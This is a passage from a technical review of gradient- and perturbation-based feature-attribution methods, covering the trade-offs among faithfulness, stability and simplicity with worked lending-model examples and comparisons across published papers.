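SmoothGrad's results differ between the cubic and the sine because the functions differ, and trained networks vary in the same way. Yeh and colleagues compared an ordinary digit classifier with one trained to resist adversarial changes to its inputs. Every explanation method they tried had lower sensitivity and lower infidelity on the resistant classifier. On the ordinary classifier, more smoothing kept lowering SmoothGrad's sensitivity, but its infidelity fell at first and then rose.

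In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) trace noisy gradients to the sharp transitions of ReLU networks, which sometimes base a prediction on individual pixels. Methods such as Grad-CAM produce smoother maps by explaining a substitute for the network, and the researchers define and measure the resulting "explanation gap". For the cubic, SmoothGrad's substitute is $x^3 + 3\delta^2 x$, the original function after Gaussian blurring, and SmoothGrad gives that function's gradient exactly.

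Arrighi, Belloni and colleagues (2026), in *On the Properties of Feature Attribution for Supervised Contrastive Learning*, kept the explanation methods fixed and varied the training. They trained networks on two image datasets with either the usual classification loss or losses that pull images of the same class together in the network's internal representation. Grad-CAM's explanations tended to be more faithful, more stable and less complex for the networks trained with the second kind of loss. These explanations also tended to differ less from one class to another, which is a drawback for a user who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

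## When do faithfulness, stability and simplicity conflict?

Faithfulness and stability conflict when the model behaves differently from one input to the next, and how much they conflict depends on the measure of faithfulness. If a faithful explanation has to match the gradient, smoothing the gradient can only reduce faithfulness. If it has to predict the effect of larger changes to the input, moderate smoothing can improve both properties. Simplicity can conflict with faithfulness even when the model is linear.

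### Between the gradient and a constant explanation

An explanation that never changes is perfectly stable, whatever the model does. Other stability measures have the same weakness. For example, *k*-stability is higher when a method keeps the features' scores clearly apart across repeated runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) notes that a method can reach the maximum *k*-stability if its scores settle on arbitrary, distinct constants unrelated to the model.

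At the other extreme, the gradient-matching loss is zero at every input, so each explanation equals the gradient there. If all similarities are positive, the average-difference loss is zero only when all the explanations are equal. Both losses can therefore be zero over a region only if the gradient is constant there, which makes the model linear in that region.

For two inputs, the cost of anything in between is easy to calculate. Suppose their gradients differ by $D$ and the user wants explanations that differ by only $s$. The cheapest way is to move each explanation towards the other by $(D - s)/2$, which gives a gradient-matching loss of

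$$2\left(\frac{D - s}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{(D - s)^2}{2}.$$

The gradients of applicants A and B in the lending example differ by 3.

| Difference between the explanations | Average-difference loss | Lowest possible gradient-matching loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (exact gradients) | 18 | 0 |
| 2.7 | 14.58 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 3.645 |
| 0 (shared average) | 0 | 4.5 |

A user who wants somewhat more stable explanations gives up little faithfulness, even when faithfulness is measured by gradient matching. Going from 3 to 2.7 removes 19% of the stability loss and adds only 1% of the faithfulness loss that perfect stability would cause. Going from 0.3 to 0 removes the last 1% of the stability loss but adds 19% of that faithfulness loss.

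The gap $D$ depends on the model's curvature, meaning how fast its gradient changes. Yeh and colleagues show that if the curvature near an input is at most $L$, the gradient's max-sensitivity at radius $r$ is at most $Lr$. Under the same condition, the gradient's infidelity is at most $L^2/2$ times the average fourth power of the perturbation's length. A model with low curvature therefore has gradients that are both stable and faithful. No finite $L$ bounds the curvature at the lending model's income threshold, where the gradient jumps, or at the bends in a ReLU network.

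### Simplicity and the linear case

Tadesse and colleagues state that faithfulness, stability, smoothness and low complexity cannot all be maximised unless the function is linear. For a fixed set of inputs, faithfulness and stability can both be maximised without linearity if the gradients agree at those inputs. For example, two applicants with incomes below 2 both have the gradient $(0, 1)$, so their gradient explanations are perfectly faithful and perfectly stable, even though the model's gradient changes at a higher income.

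A linear model also does not guarantee an explanation that is perfect on all four properties. For example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 3x_1 + x_2$ has gradient $(3, 1)$ everywhere. The gradient explanation has no gradient-matching loss and no stability loss, but for each input it has a smoothness loss of 8 and a complexity of 4. Scores of $(2, 2)$ are perfectly smooth but have a gradient-matching loss of 2, and scores of $(0, 0)$ are perfectly simple but have a gradient-matching loss of 10. Under the losses that Tadesse and colleagues define, all four properties can be perfect together only if the function is constant, because zero complexity requires all-zero scores, which match the gradient only if it is zero everywhere.

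The conflict remains even if we measure simplicity by counting non-zero scores instead of adding up their sizes. For $f = 4x_1$, the gradient $(4, 0)$ is faithful and stable and has only one non-zero score, but its smoothness loss is 32. Spreading scores over related features makes an explanation smoother but less sparse, so a user who wants a simple explanation has to choose between smoothness and sparsity.

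Tadesse and colleagues cite Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) for the point that a less complex explanation is often less expressive, which can make it less faithful. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity by entropy. With $p_i = |w_i| / \sum_j |w_j|$ as the share of feature $i$ in the total, the entropy is

$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

Entropy is zero when one feature has the whole score and highest when all the features have equal shares. Shrinking every score by the same factor doesn't lower it, so a method can't look simple by giving tiny scores. But lowering entropy still conflicts with faithfulness. The scores $(3, 1)$ have an entropy of 0.56, and reducing it to zero means dropping one feature. Dropping $x_2$ gives the smaller gradient-matching loss, which is 1.

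### Does smoothing cost faithfulness?

Two papers seem to disagree about whether faithfulness and stability conflict. Yeh and colleagues prove that the right amount of smoothing can lower both sensitivity and infidelity. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can become less faithful as it becomes more stable. They say they are the first to introduce this trade-off, but *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already used a quadratic approximation to identify a trade-off between the accuracy and robustness of image explanations.

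Yeh and colleagues smooth any explanation method by replacing its scores at $x$ with a weighted average of its scores at nearby inputs $z$. SmoothGrad is the case where the method is the gradient and the weights are Gaussian. Under their stability theorem, the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation at $x$ is no higher than the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation around $x$. The theorem needs no assumption about the model, but because its bound is an average over neighbours, smoothing can still make the explanation less stable at a particular input. For applicant A, the gradient's max-sensitivity at a radius of 0.5 is zero, and SmoothGrad with $\sigma = 1$ raises it to 0.45 because it mixes in gradients from the other side of the threshold. SmoothGrad can likewise be less stable than the gradient on the exponential without contradicting the theorem.

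The theorem on faithfulness is more demanding. It bounds the infidelity of the averaged explanation $\Phi_k$ by a multiple of the original explanation's infidelity, averaged over the neighbourhood:

$$\text{INFD}(\Phi_k, x) \;\le\; \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \int \text{INFD}(\Phi, z)\, k(x, z)\, dz.$$

Here $k(x, z)$ is the weight that $z$ gets in the average. The constant $C_2$ measures how much of the neighbours' error remains after averaging. If half the nearby explanations overestimate an effect by 1 and the other half underestimate it by 1, their average is right and $C_2$ is 0. If they all make the same error, $C_2$ is 1. The constant $C_1$ compares how much the model's response to a perturbation varies across the neighbourhood to how badly the neighbours' explanations predict the response at $x$. It is small when the explanations fluctuate but the model's responses do not.

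Smoothing is sure to help when the fraction is below 1 and the neighbourhood's average infidelity is close to the infidelity at $x$, which Yeh and colleagues say is usual. For example, if $C_1 = 0.01$, $C_2$ must be below 0.8. The paper's condition, $C_1 \le 1/\sqrt{2}$, is too weak, since the denominator is positive only when $C_1$ is below 1/4. The triangle inequality gives a similar result for any $C_1$ below 1, with a factor of $C_2/(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$.

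Yeh and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model of two features, $a$ and $b$, whose gradient switches between $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ whenever the difference between the features passes a whole number. At $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that $b$ has no effect. Yet increasing $b$ to 15.9 raises the output to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which correctly predicts the rise of 2. The average is also much more stable, since raising $b$ to just 12.1 flips the gradient to $(0, 1)$.

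However, the average in this example is worse than the plain gradient when judged by gradient matching, with a loss of 0.5 instead of 0. Tadesse and colleagues point out that Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to gradient matching when the perturbations are Gaussian and similarity is Euclidean distance. Under that measure, the gradient is perfectly faithful by definition, so smoothing can never make it more faithful.

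A function with a slow wave and a fast ripple shows both results at once:

$$f(x) = \sin x + 0.1 \sin 20x, \qquad f'(x) = \cos x + 2\cos 20x.$$

The ripple hardly affects the output but dominates the gradient. With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad's score is $e^{-\sigma^2/2}\cos x + 2e^{-200\sigma^2}\cos 20x$, so a little noise removes the ripple, but flattening the wave takes much more. The table shows the results at $x = 0$. For infidelity, the perturbation moves the input by one full ripple, about 0.314, in either direction. The stability column gives the change in the score between $x = 0$ and an input half a ripple away.

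| Noise level $\sigma$ | Score | Change in score | Gradient matching | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 3.00 | 4.01 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.15 | 1.01 | 0.06 | 3.96 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 5.73 | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.002 | 8.21 | 0.071 |

Stability improves with every step down the table. Gradient matching steadily worsens, as Tan and Tian would expect, while infidelity falls and then rises, as Yeh and colleagues found for digit images. If the perturbations were much shorter than the ripple, the plain gradient would also have lower infidelity than any smoothed version in the table. The two papers therefore differ mainly on how large a change a faithful explanation should describe.

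Yeh and colleagues smoothed with a radius of 0.2 and averaged the results over 50 images. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the gradient's sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. On ImageNet, where the perturbations removed square patches, sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59 but infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. They report that smoothing improved both measures for every method and dataset, but two results did not change. These were the gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs (1.15), and guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet (0.15).

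Infidelity on MNIST later rose as the researchers increased the radius from 0.1 to 2.0. They rescaled each explanation for the best fit before measuring its infidelity, so the rise means the pattern of scores became less accurate. In the ripple example, by contrast, infidelity rises only because the score shrinks.

Yeh and colleagues also show that extreme instability can be a sign of unfaithfulness. If the explanation's predictions change much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, the explanation must have high infidelity somewhere in the neighbourhood. At least some of the instability is then a defect of the explanation and can be removed without hiding anything about the model.

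Tan and Tian's argument applies to any model, but shows only that smoothing may reduce faithfulness. For a quadratic function, SmoothGrad doesn't reduce faithfulness. They also prove that composing a non-robust model with a kernel, which blurs the model, gives strictly more stable explanations. The cubic and the exponential show that this result can't hold for every function and every measure of stability. Tan and Tian tested their results on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

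### Stable explanations from stable models

Tan and Tian also prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations. A robust model therefore gives stable explanations without sacrificing faithfulness. If the model treats similar inputs similarly, an explanation can follow it exactly and still change little between them.

A model can be robust in the sense that its output barely changes between neighbouring inputs, and still have an erratic gradient. The ripple in the last example changes the output by at most 0.2 but the gradient by as much as 4. To be stable, gradient explanations need a model whose gradient changes slowly, which is the condition Wang and colleagues identify.

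Explanations based on differences in output can be stable even where the gradient jumps. If the output changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, the effect of resetting a feature to zero changes by at most $2K$ per unit, because it is a difference between two outputs. A SHAP score that uses zero for unknown features is an average of such differences, so it has the same limit. As an applicant's income rises from 1.9 to 2.1, the gradient for income jumps from 0 to 3, while this SHAP score rises only from 0 to 0.3. The SHAP score describes the model correctly on both sides of the threshold, so its stability doesn't make it less faithful.

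Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, require a third kind of robustness, in which the model's output does not change too fast as features are masked. They prove that relaxed forms of stability hold under this condition, and they smooth the classifier to meet it. A user of such a method has to deploy the smoothed classifier, because the guarantee does not cover the original one.

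Robustness to adversarial changes in the input may not be enough for stable explanations either. Chen describes a study of models whose classifications ranged from weakly to strongly robust. A flat loss landscape, where small changes to the input barely affect the loss, made the classifications robust but was not the main source of robust explanations. This fits the ripple example, where the gradient varies even though the output is steady. But adversarial training can help. In the comparison of digit classifiers by Yeh and colleagues, it lowered the gradient's sensitivity from 2.32 to 0.21.

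### The explanation gap

For images, simplicity usually means a map without speckle. Mehrpanah and colleagues call the speckle "complexity", but it is closer to a lack of smoothness in the sense used here, because it concerns differences between neighbouring pixels. To measure it, they split the map into spatial waves, from broad shapes to pixel-sized detail, and compute the average frequency, weighted by each wave's power, which they call the expected frequency.

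They measure faithfulness by the explanation gap, which is the squared distance between the gradients of the model and of the substitute $\tilde f$ that a method explains, added up over the data:

$$\int \bigl\|\nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x)\bigr\|^2\, dx.$$

This is the same as gradient matching. The substitute is often implicit and inaccessible, so the researchers estimate the gap by how much a method changes the expected frequency. The table gives their averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000, for a network trained on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet. The researchers trained the network once with ordinary ReLU units and once with a smooth version of them.

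| Method | Frequency, ReLU | Gap, ReLU | Frequency, smooth units | Gap, smooth units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

For the ReLU network, the three methods that produce much smoother maps also have much larger gaps. This is not independent evidence of a trade-off, because when a method lowers the expected frequency, the estimated gap equals the reduction. The two numbers in each row therefore have to add up to the plain gradient's 0.390. Any method that simplifies the map would show the same trade-off, whether or not it removed anything important.

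The estimate can also miss serious errors because shifting or rotating a map doesn't change its expected frequency, a property Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage. For example, a gradient map moved 50 pixels to the left would highlight the wrong part of the image and still have an estimated gap of zero. The definition in terms of gradients would detect this error.

Using smooth units in the network almost halves the expected frequency of the plain gradient, from 0.390 to 0.202, which leaves little for SmoothGrad to remove. The gradient is perfectly faithful by definition in both networks. Changing the model can therefore reduce the conflict in a way that smoothing its explanations cannot, though the user then explains a different network. The architecture also matters. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM's estimated gap was 0.130 for ResNet50, a convolutional network, and 0.041 for a vision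 transformer.

### What is provably impossible

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) cites a result by Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) that no attribution can be both complete and weakly dependent on the input. An attribution is complete if its scores account for the model's whole output. It is weakly dependent if its scores stay the same wherever the input lies within one linear piece of the model.

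Above the income threshold, the lending model is $3x_1 + x_2 - 6$. If the scores must sum to the output, they must change whenever the output does. If they are weights on the features, no fixed pair can reproduce the output everywhere above the threshold, because a weighted sum of the features has no constant term to match the −6. The shared scores $(1.5, 0.25)$ reproduced the outputs of applicants A and B exactly, but for an applicant with an income of 4 and savings of 2 they give 6.5 instead of 8. Function matching and stability were compatible for A and B only because there were two scores to adjust and two outputs to match.

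*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2023) proves that, for some models, no attribution method can both vary continuously with the input and always point people to an effective way to change the model's decision.

An example with one feature shows why. Suppose a model approves applicants when $x$ is at most −1 or at least 1, and each applicant can change $x$ by up to 1. An applicant at −0.5 can succeed only by lowering $x$, which requires a negative score, while an applicant at 0.5 can succeed only by raising it, which requires a positive score. A score that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, and the applicant there gets no advice even though approval is within reach. Stable and useful advice is still possible for some models. If more income always helps, for example, a positive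 score for income works for everyone.

**Being accurate in every neighbourhood.** *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) treats an explanation as a simple function $g$, chosen from a class $\mathcal{G}$, that approximates the model $f$ near an input $x_0$. Let $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ be the lowest worst-case error over all inputs achievable by any function in $\mathcal{G}$. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem shows that, however accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood of $x_0$, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. The proof constructs this second neighbourhood along the straight line from $x_0$ to the input where the explanation's error is largest. It makes no assumption about the form of the model.

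For applicants with savings of 2 and incomes from 0 to 4, the best straight line for the lending model is wrong by up to 1.5 points. A line that gives income no weight is exactly right around applicant A, but it is wrong by 6 points at an income of 4. When the model belongs to the simple class, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is 0 and the theorem imposes no limit. The bad neighbourhood is also chosen to suit the proof and may contain inputs that no user cares about, so the theorem doesn't show that explanations fail in neighbourhoods people would choose.

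*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) concludes that an explanation of a single input gives no tangible information about the decision function unless the user can assume that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable. For instance, the user can't tell from A's gradient of $(0, 1)$ whether income starts to matter at 2 or at 1.001. On this view, stability helps make a faithful explanation useful, because it lets the user apply the explanation beyond one point. But the stability has to come from the model. If a method creates it by smoothing, the user may infer a regularity that the model lacks.

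Caraker and colleagues prove that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated. A complete ranking orders every pair of features, and a stable ranking stays the same after retraining. The proof takes two correlated features and two models that rely on them in opposite orders. A complete ranking must put one feature first, and a stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable is unfaithful to one model. Under symmetric training, both orders will occur.

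The problem is common. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. In their credit example, income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, and each can rank as the most important feature in about half of 20 training runs. They propose averaging SHAP importances over many models. This reduces reversals to below 1% with at least 25 models, but leaves equivalent features tied.

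This theorem matters to a lender who retrains regularly and tells applicants which factor counted most. It doesn't limit how stable one trained model's explanations can be across similar inputs, so a lender explaining a single deployed model can ignore it. A similar problem arises when a noisy explanation method is run repeatedly on one model. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* shows that even a faithful, unbiased method can fail to rank two features consistently when the difference between their true importances is small relative to the noise. Reporting a tie would then be more faithful than ranking them.

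## Which explanation methods are already solutions to an optimisation problem?

Many popular explanation methods, including the gradient, SmoothGrad, occlusion, LIME and SHAP, already produce scores that minimise a faithfulness loss. They differ mainly in which changes to the input the loss covers. Tadesse and colleagues' distinction between encouraging a property and optimising for it is therefore less sharp than it seems. But the designers of these methods fixed the loss in advance, and none of the losses compares the explanations of different inputs.

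### The explanation with the lowest infidelity

Let $\Delta(I) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ be the actual change in output when we subtract a perturbation $I$ from the input. Yeh and colleagues looked for the scores $w$ that minimise the infidelity,

$$\mathbb{E}_I\bigl[(I \cdot w - \Delta(I))^2\bigr].$$

This is a least-squares regression. Each perturbation is a data point, its entries are the predictors, the change in output is the response, and the scores are the coefficients. Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[I\, \Delta(I)]$, so if the matrix on the left is invertible,

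$$w^* = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[I I^\top]\bigr)^{-1}\, \mathbb{E}[I\, \Delta(I)].$$

For a given model and input, the answer depends only on the distribution of perturbations, and several familiar methods correspond to particular distributions.

Suppose the perturbation picks one of the $d$ features at random and lowers it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The matrix is then diagonal, with every diagonal entry equal to $\varepsilon^2/d$. If $\Delta_i$ is the drop in output when feature $i$ is lowered, the vector on the right has entries $\varepsilon \Delta_i / d$. The best score for feature $i$ is $w_i = \Delta_i / \varepsilon$, which approaches the gradient as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

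If the perturbation instead sets one random feature to zero, the same calculation gives $w_i = \Delta_i / x_i$, where $\Delta_i$ is the drop in output when feature $i$ is removed. Multiplying $w_i$ by $x_i$ gives $\Delta_i$, which is the feature's occlusion score.

Shapley values come from perturbations that set a whole subset $S$ of the features to zero. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if each subset has the weight

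$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d - |S|)}.$$

Very small and very large subsets get the most weight. The weight is infinite when $S$ contains every feature, which forces the contributions $w_i x_i$ to sum exactly to $f(x) - f(0)$. Yeh and colleagues treat these weights as probabilities, which cannot be infinite, so their version of the result needs the same constraint. *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) notes that other weightings of the subsets also produce recognisable attributions.

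### Two features that interact

Suppose a lender's model multiplies income by savings, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. An applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 2 gets a score of 6. Setting income, savings or both to zero lowers the score by 6, because the product becomes zero. Let $\phi_1 = 3w_1$ and $\phi_2 = 2w_2$ be the drops that an explanation predicts for removing income and savings, respectively.

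If the perturbations remove one feature at a time, contributions of 6 and 6 predict every drop correctly. They correspond to scores of $(2, 3)$, which is also the gradient. But they imply that removing both features would cause a drop of 12 points, twice the true figure.

If the perturbations are equally likely to remove income, savings or both, the infidelity is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\bigl[(\phi_1 - 6)^2 + (\phi_2 - 6)^2 + (\phi_1 + \phi_2 - 6)^2\bigr],$$

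and the minimum is at contributions of 4 and 4, or scores of $(1.33, 2)$. Every prediction is now wrong by 2 points.

| Scores | Contributions | Infidelity, one feature removed | Infidelity, one or both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 3)$ | 6 and 6 | 0 | 12 |
| $(1.33, 2)$ | 4 and 4 | 4 | 4 |
| $(1, 1.5)$, from Shapley values | 3 and 3 | 9 | 6 |

More generally, if both features are removed together with probability $p$ and each is removed alone with probability $(1 - p)/2$, each contribution is $6(1 + p)/(1 + 3p)$. This falls from 6 towards the Shapley value of 3 as $p$ approaches 1. At exactly $p = 1$, any two contributions that sum to 6 are optimal, because the features are never removed separately.

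The interaction causes the disagreement. In the earlier lending model, removing applicant B's income lowers the score by 3 points, removing savings lowers it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5. Because these effects add up, any mix of single and joint removals gives the same contributions. When features do interact, a user has to decide which changes matter before asking for the best explanation. Sarpong and Commey list the perturbation distribution as one of five choices that define an attribution, and ask researchers to report it.

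Yeh and colleagues also designed two perturbations for images and calculated the optimal explanation for each. One moves the image to a blank baseline with random noise added, and the other removes a random square. For the noisy baseline on handwritten digits, the optimal explanation had an infidelity of 0.51, against 1.52 for the best of the other methods. For square removal on CIFAR-10, the optimal explanation had an infidelity of 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP. These low values are expected, because the explanations minimise infidelity. The stability of the square-removal explanation varied by dataset, with the lowest max-sensitivity of the methods tested on the digits but the highest on ImageNet.

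### What SmoothGrad and LIME minimise

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight methods, including SmoothGrad, LIME and Integrated Gradients, minimise a loss over some neighbourhood of the input. For SmoothGrad the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\bigl[\|\nabla f(x + \varepsilon) - w\|^2\bigr].$$

The mean of a set of vectors has the smallest average squared distance to them, so the solution is the average gradient that SmoothGrad calculates. With enough noisy copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives the best possible explanation as measured by gradient matching averaged over the neighbourhood. It optimises a kind of faithfulness and only encourages stability, which is consistent with its failure to improve stability on the cubic and the exponential. Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM do not fit this framework.

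*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) points out that any explanation method is optimal if the loss is the distance from that method's own output. Minimising a loss therefore matters only if the loss measures something the user wants.

LIME's loss depends heavily on its sampling scheme. For a text, LIME first picks at random how many words to keep, then picks which ones, so very short versions come up about as often as versions with half the words. It then weights each version by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is its distance from the original and $\sigma$ is a chosen width. How much an error counts depends on both how often LIME samples that version and its weight, so changing either one changes the best explanation. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices as heuristic and show that they do not give Shapley values. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*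 adds that LIME implementations don't seem to hold back samples for validation, so the explanation may overfit a small sample.

LIME's limit $K$ allows a trade-off between faithfulness and complexity, although Ribeiro and colleagues kept $K$ constant in their experiments. Stability between inputs cannot enter the trade-off, because LIME's total loss for $N$ inputs is

$$L_1(w^{(1)}) + L_2(w^{(2)}) + \dots + L_N(w^{(N)}).$$

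Each term contains only one explanation, so optimising each explanation separately minimises the total. A stability loss contains differences such as $w^{(1)} - w^{(2)}$, so the best explanation for one applicant depends on the explanation given to another. A LIME user can increase $\sigma$ to try to make neighbouring explanations more alike, but this also changes how LIME measures faithfulness.

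Direct optimisation lets the user choose the loss, instead of accepting the one implied by a sampling scheme, and combine it with other losses. POE does this for feature attributions, and some of its losses link different inputs. Researchers had already applied parts of this approach to other kinds of explanation.

### Masks that keep or destroy a prediction

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, searched for the smallest part of an image whose removal stops a network recognising the object. Their explanation is a mask $m$ with values between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it with a blur, a constant colour or noise. If $\Phi(x, m)$ is the altered image and $f$ is the probability of the class, the "deletion game" is

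$$\min_m\ \lambda\,\|1 - m\|_1 + f(\Phi(x, m)).$$

The first term measures how much of the image the mask removes. The "preservation game" minimises $\lambda\|m\|_1 - f(\Phi(x, m))$ to keep as little of the image as possible while keeping the probability high.

The preservation and deletion games can select very different regions. If a photograph shows several seals and one is enough for recognition, the smallest region to keep is one seal, but the smallest region to delete contains them all. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows such a photograph. If the network instead needs several parts of an object together, all of them must be kept, but deleting any one is enough. This second pattern may be more common, since *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that deletion generally changed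 fewer pixels than preservation kept.

Fong and Vedaldi found that minimising the deletion loss as written gives poor explanations, because the search finds small artificial patterns that fool the neural network. In one image the mask contained swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it contained sharp marks in the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, shifted it slightly at random, and added a penalty for differences between neighbouring cells. The penalty is a smoothness loss, but its purpose here is to protect faithfulness.

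The resulting masks located smaller critical regions than the other methods tested did. Fong and Vedaldi drew a box around each method's highlighted region, blurred the image inside it, and recorded the smallest box that lowered the network's score by a set amount. Their method's boxes were the smallest on average for score reductions of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%. In one photograph of a truck, another method highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

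The weight $\lambda$ is awkward to set because it trades off an area against a probability. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (2019) avoids this weight by fixing the mask's area and finding the mask of that size with the greatest effect.

Dabkowski and Gal combined both games in one loss:

$$\lambda_1 \text{TV}(m) + \lambda_2 \text{AV}(m) - \log f(\Phi(x, m)) + \lambda_3 f(\Phi(x, 1 - m))^{\lambda_4}.$$

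$\text{TV}$ adds up the squared differences between neighbouring mask values and $\text{AV}$ is the average mask value, so the first two terms favour smooth, small regions. The third term favours masks that keep enough of the image for recognition, and the fourth favours masks that leave nothing recognisable outside them. Searching for a mask usually takes more than 100 steps per image and tends to overfit, so Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 images to produce masks that minimise this loss. This network can process more than 100 images a second.

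Dabkowski and Gal tested how often a box around the mask failed to match the labelled object in ImageNet photographs. With GoogLeNet as the classifier, the error rate was 36.9% for the masking network, 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's masks, 41.7% for the gradient and 46.3% for a fixed box in the centre. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because the masking network builds on its own image classifier and receives the name of the class, so it might outline the object whether or not GoogLeNet relies on it. They also describe a classifier that could identify polar bears by the snow. A faithful mask for that classifier would miss the bear and count as an error.

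Their loss was a weighted sum of several properties, and it came well before POE. However, they chose one set of weights for all ImageNet images, and the loss has no term that compares the masks of similar images.

### Searching for the best ranking of words

Researchers often judge explanations of text classifiers by comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so Zhou and Shah asked why anyone uses an explanation that does not optimise them. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted probability when the top-ranked words are removed, and it should be high. Sufficiency is the fall when only those words are kept, and it should be low. Zhou and Shah averaged each measure over every cut-off, from no words to all of them, and optimised comprehensiveness minus sufficiency.

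Both measures depend only on the ranking of the words. A sentence of 19 words, the average in Zhou and Shah's data, has about $10^{17}$ possible rankings, too many to try. Beam search builds a ranking from the top. It tries each word in first place, keeps the most promising candidates, tries each remaining word in second place, and continues until it has ranked them all. This works because the contribution of each cut-off depends only on the words ranked so far. With one candidate kept at a time, the search checks only 190 partial rankings for 19 words. Zhou and Shah kept up to 100 candidates.

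They explained a RoBERTa language model that classifies sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank as positive or negative. The last column of the table gives the share of words that had to be removed, in order of rank, before the prediction flipped. The search did not optimise this measure.

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Difference | Words removed to flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
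| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 | 0.720 | 25.2% |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 | 0.649 | 28.1% |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 | 0.578 | 36.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.525 | 0.044 | 0.481 | 39.6% |
| Occlusion | 0.509 | 0.040 | 0.469 | 40.6% |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 | 0.218 | 54.5% |
| Random ranking | 0.218 | 0.212 | 0.006 | 72.3% |

Beam search took 4.37 seconds per explanation, compared with 4.75 for LIME. Keeping only one candidate at each step cut the search time to 0.38 seconds, and the search still beat LIME, with a difference of 0.697.

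The ranking of methods depends on the measure. Occlusion is provably optimal for two other measures: whether removing the top-ranked word flips the prediction, and how well the scores' ranking matches the effects of removing each word alone. On the second, occlusion had a correlation of 1, LIME had 0.527 and beam search had 0.438.

Zhou and Shah also tested the methods on models whose reasoning they partly knew. They randomised the labels of the reviews, inserted text that revealed the new label, and trained a model on the result. They checked what share of the inserted words each method ranked at the top. When they added a sentence only to reviews with a positive label, beam search found 92% of the words and LIME 84%. When they added sentences to both classes, beam search found 67% and LIME 72%. In the first case, removing a positive sentence leaves what looks like a negative review, a change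 that scores highly on comprehensiveness. In the second case, removal doesn't produce a typical review of the other class. Optimising a measure therefore helped most where the measure suited the model, and treating a measure as a target remains risky more generally.

The search also returns only a ranking, adjusted to show which words count against the prediction, so it can't show that one word matters twice as much as another. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had already searched for sets of words that optimise the same two properties at a few fixed sizes.

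### Training a model to produce its own explanations

*Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2021) builds explanation properties into the training of a text classifier. The classifier, based on the language model BERT, predicts a label and selects the sentences that support it. The training also changes the predictions, so the explanations are not strictly post-hoc.

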